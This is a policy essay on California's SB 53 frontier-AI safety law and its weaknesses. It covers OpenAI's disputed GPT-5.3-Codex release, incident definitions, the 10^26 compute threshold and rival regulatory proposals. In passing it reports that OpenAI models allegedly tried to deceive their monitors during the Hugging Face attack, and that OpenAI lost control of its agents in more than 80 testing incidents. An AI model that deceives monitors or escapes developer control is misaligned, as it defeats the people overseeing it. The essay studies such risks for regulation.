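A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less in them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The reason may be more innocent, since a company might want room to experiment in a policy without risking a fine each time an experiment fails. Either way, the state can enforce only the more cautious promises.

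Vague wording also helps a company, as a dispute in the law's second month showed. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving users or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

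Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company read its framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

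Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release, and that an earlier, weaker model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work.

The timing of the clarification is OpenAI's weakest point. A rule does not bind a company much if the company can explain what the rule means in the same document that announces a release. SB 53's good-faith exemption may not help OpenAI either. It protects companies accused of making misleading statements, but the Midas Project mainly accused OpenAI of not following its framework, and the statute has no good-faith exemption for that.

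The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no ruling or penalty over the release appears to have followed. But because of the law, OpenAI had to defend its reading of a document in 2026 that a court might one day interpret, whereas a year earlier the Midas Project could only have accused it of breaking a promise.

### Break-ins that may not count as incidents

The law's incident reports should have been its most useful product, given what happened in the summer of 2026. But SB 53 recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

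1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

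Anthropic's four break-ins injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and involved no concealment that the company could find. If its account is right, none of them meets the law's definition. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, because California alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive their monitors. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

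Even when an incident qualifies, the public learns little about it. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of them each year. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out most of the detail to keep the companies anonymous.

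California has learned more by using its older powers. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, after subpoenaing the company in September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

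OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Both sides may be right, since OpenAI published far more than it had to, and a subpoena still seems to have produced about three times as many incidents as it had published.

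Bonta's two claims rest on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The penalty for an unfair practice is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by OpenAI's two named entities, the total would be $400,000. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter much more. One advantage of these laws over SB 53 in a case like this is that the state doesn't have to fit the attack into a list of incidents legislators drew up in 2025.

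Ziosi and colleagues say that California's first decisions in applying SB 53 will shape how it manages AI risks for years. They single out which companies the law should cover, how detailed a company's framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The decision about detail seems the most likely to last. If the state accepts a vague framework in the first year, other companies can copy it and cite it as precedent, much as employers persuaded judges to accept their grievance procedures. Asking for more detail at the start would burden the state very little. The contributors to their report know the practical problems well but are not detached observers, because one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

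### New York, Illinois, Europe and the White House

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed with laws that are also based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union and the White House took different approaches.

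| Measure | Timing | Main requirements | Does it raise practice or record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework and release reports; confidential summaries on internal use; incidents within 15 days | Mostly records it for the leading developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar documents; incidents within 72 hours; a new office in the state's financial regulator | Mostly records it, but raises the speed of incident reports |
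| Illinois's law | Enacted July 2026; audits from 2028 | Similar documents, then outside audits | Raises it once the audits start |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | A risk report to the EU's AI Office before release; outside evaluation in most cases; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Raises it, mainly in what regulators see |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Internal controls and a team to check them; an outside auditor; a board committee | May raise it inside companies, but adds little public disclosure |

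New York's law ended up stricter than California's SB 53, but it was weakened first. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The similarity helps companies, which can write one set of documents for both states, but a fault in California's definitions may also appear in New York's law.

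The EU code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, must still show the regulator in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that sign must provide more than the American laws require, including a reasoned case for why a model's risks are acceptable. However, much of this goes to the AI Office in confidence, so a European official may know much more about a model than a Californian who reads its system card.

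Companies that joined the accord promised to bring in outside auditors sooner than any of the American laws requires, but nobody can fine a company for withdrawing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but warned that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

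### The 10^26 line

SB 53's computing threshold of 10^26 operations came from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California still used the number in its law eight months later. In 2023 hardly any model had reached the threshold, and people expected the next generations to pass it.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. California's law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anthropic's figure also includes those later stages, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Some of the best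 AI models in the world therefore seem to fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

This does not take Anthropic outside the law. "Most" implies that some models used more, and one reply to the forum post suggests that the company's largest, Mythos and Fable, are among them. A company that has trained even one model above the line is a frontier developer, and the statute sets no date on which that status ends. But many of the duties depend on the model as well as the company:

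| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller model from a company that has also trained one above the line | Company that has never crossed the line |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Continues, but the framework has to cover only the larger models | Lapses |
| Publish a report at release | Lapses for the smaller model | Lapses |
| Report critical safety incidents | Lapses for the smaller model, though the law encourages it | Lapses |
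| Send the state summaries on internal use | Lapses for the smaller model | Lapses |
| Avoid misleading statements | Lapses for claims about the smaller model's catastrophic risk; continues for claims about following the framework | Lapses |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Continues for all general-purpose models | Lapses, apart from California's general whistleblower law |

A company could still bind itself by including smaller models in its framework, since the law penalises it for failing to follow the framework. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce such a promise for a model outside the law's definition.

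Under the counting rule, an update can bring a model under the law even if it makes little difference to the model's abilities. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a model's original training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model is not covered. If the developer later spends another 2 × 10^25 on an update, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated model is covered. The rule is also unclear for distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, because SB 53 doesn't say whether the larger model's computing counts towards the smaller one's total. This problem was known at the time, since New York's 2025 bill had explicitly covered some distilled models before it was amended.

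Outsiders could not have noticed that the threshold was failing. The same reply to backslashN's post gives its author's earlier estimate of about 3 × 10^26 operations for the original training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models, three times the legal threshold. The author now thinks some of those models fell below it. Companies don't have to state how much computing a model took in the report they publish at release, so readers can't tell whether the law required a given system card or the company published it voluntarily.

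An advantage of the threshold is that a developer can work out before training whether a model will be covered. The legislature also expected the number to become outdated and arranged a yearly review. The threshold has done little visible harm so far, because Anthropic has published system cards for its main models regardless. But a legal minimum is meant for companies that would stop publishing if they could, and the law already has a gap for them.

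Anthropic has suggested other thresholds. Its 2025 proposal for transparency rules gave examples based on the company rather than the model, such as revenue of about $100 million or research spending of about $1 billion a year. A draft federal bill that it circulated in October 2026 set the computing threshold at 10^25, the level at which the EU also presumes that a model poses systemic risk. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is reasonable for a threshold based on computing alone, since computing gets cheaper. In California, though, the revenue test would exempt start-ups from writing frameworks and risk summaries.

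Switching to a different technical measure could create a new error. Kaplan, responding to OpenAI's proposal for a limit based on pretraining loss, compared that loss with Anthropic's internal index of model abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on the index, while its o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have covered GPT-4.5, the weaker model on this index, before o3.

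The simplest fix would attach the duties to the developer. Once a company had trained one model above the compute threshold, it would have to report on every new model that matched or beat that one in agreed tests, however little compute the new model took to train. SB 53's whistleblower section already works roughly this way, because it covers all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. The fix would still miss a newcomer that reached the same abilities without ever crossing the threshold, so the threshold would still have to be lowered from time to time.

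### Who can correct the law

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final law instead requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Only the legislature can make those changes. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which needs changing at least as much.

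Companies had a reasonable argument against the regulatory power, because an official who can change what a law covers can surprise them in the middle of a training run. But it is now fairly clear that removing this power makes the law slower to update. If the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027, legislators would probably pass a bill by the end of August, the governor would sign it in September, and the change would normally take effect in January 2028. Under the biology guidelines of the 1970s, the director of the National Institutes of Health could have made a change like that alone. California can move faster if two-thirds of each house agrees to treat a bill as urgent, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

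Other places gave officials more power. New York's new office can write regulations. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without new legislation, and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The EU code is due for review at least every two years. The companies in the White House accord can change its terms by agreement.

SB 53 has one flexible clause, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a company's compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. The office must withdraw this permission if the federal rule becomes weaker than that. This avoids duplicate paperwork without lowering the state's standard.

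### Proposals for models that stay inside the company

SB 53 gives more weight to internal use than most voluntary norms did in 2025, but its reporting is slow. A developer could finish a model the day after sending its quarterly summary and use it internally for almost three months before telling the state anything. The summary covers only assessments the company has carried out, and it is never made public.

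On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from four outside experts and state officials (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state itself would set baseline standards, and independent bodies would test models during training and development as well as at release. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, and order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

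CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the disclosure proposals would give developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and would require them to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI research. The computing figure would be useful because an auditor could check it against a company's records, unlike an opinion about how much AI is speeding up the work. Companies are likely to resist publishing it, because it is close to the information that Anthropic kept out of METR's public assessment.

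The panel also wants the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies. California had already passed two laws in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent verification bodies and a register of AI auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. If the state chose the auditor, a company could no longer pick a lenient one, though auditors might still hope to work for the company later.

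Amodei made some overlapping proposals for federal law on 30 November. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that they would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, whereas California keeps such reports confidential. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future models. InfoCom adds that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. The difference shows why Amodei wants a law. A company that waits three months alone gives its rivals time to gain on it, which a law would prevent within the country by making every company wait.

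None of this is law yet. California's legislators return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to carry the plan forward. If legislators pass most of it within a year, SB 53 will look like a useful first draft. Otherwise, its weak definitions will become more familiar, and companies will have based more of their paperwork on them.

### If Congress takes over

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true even without the clause that says so. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. Wiblin thinks Congress is now unlikely to override California, because voters have turned against AI. He considers a court challenge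 the greater risk. He is campaigning for the Californian plan, so his forecast may be optimistic.

California's SB 53 blocks cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore could not regulate those risks the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, restricted genetic engineering research in 1976.

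California's definitions may reach federal law even if the state loses its regulatory authority. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures. Reusing figures that companies already know avoids an argument over new ones, but such a high threshold is easier to defend for blocking a model than for reporting an incident.

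Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also thinks complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. These two conditions would limit the damage from a badly drawn federal rule. If states could not go further, a mistake like the 10^26 line would stay in force across the country until Congress corrected it.
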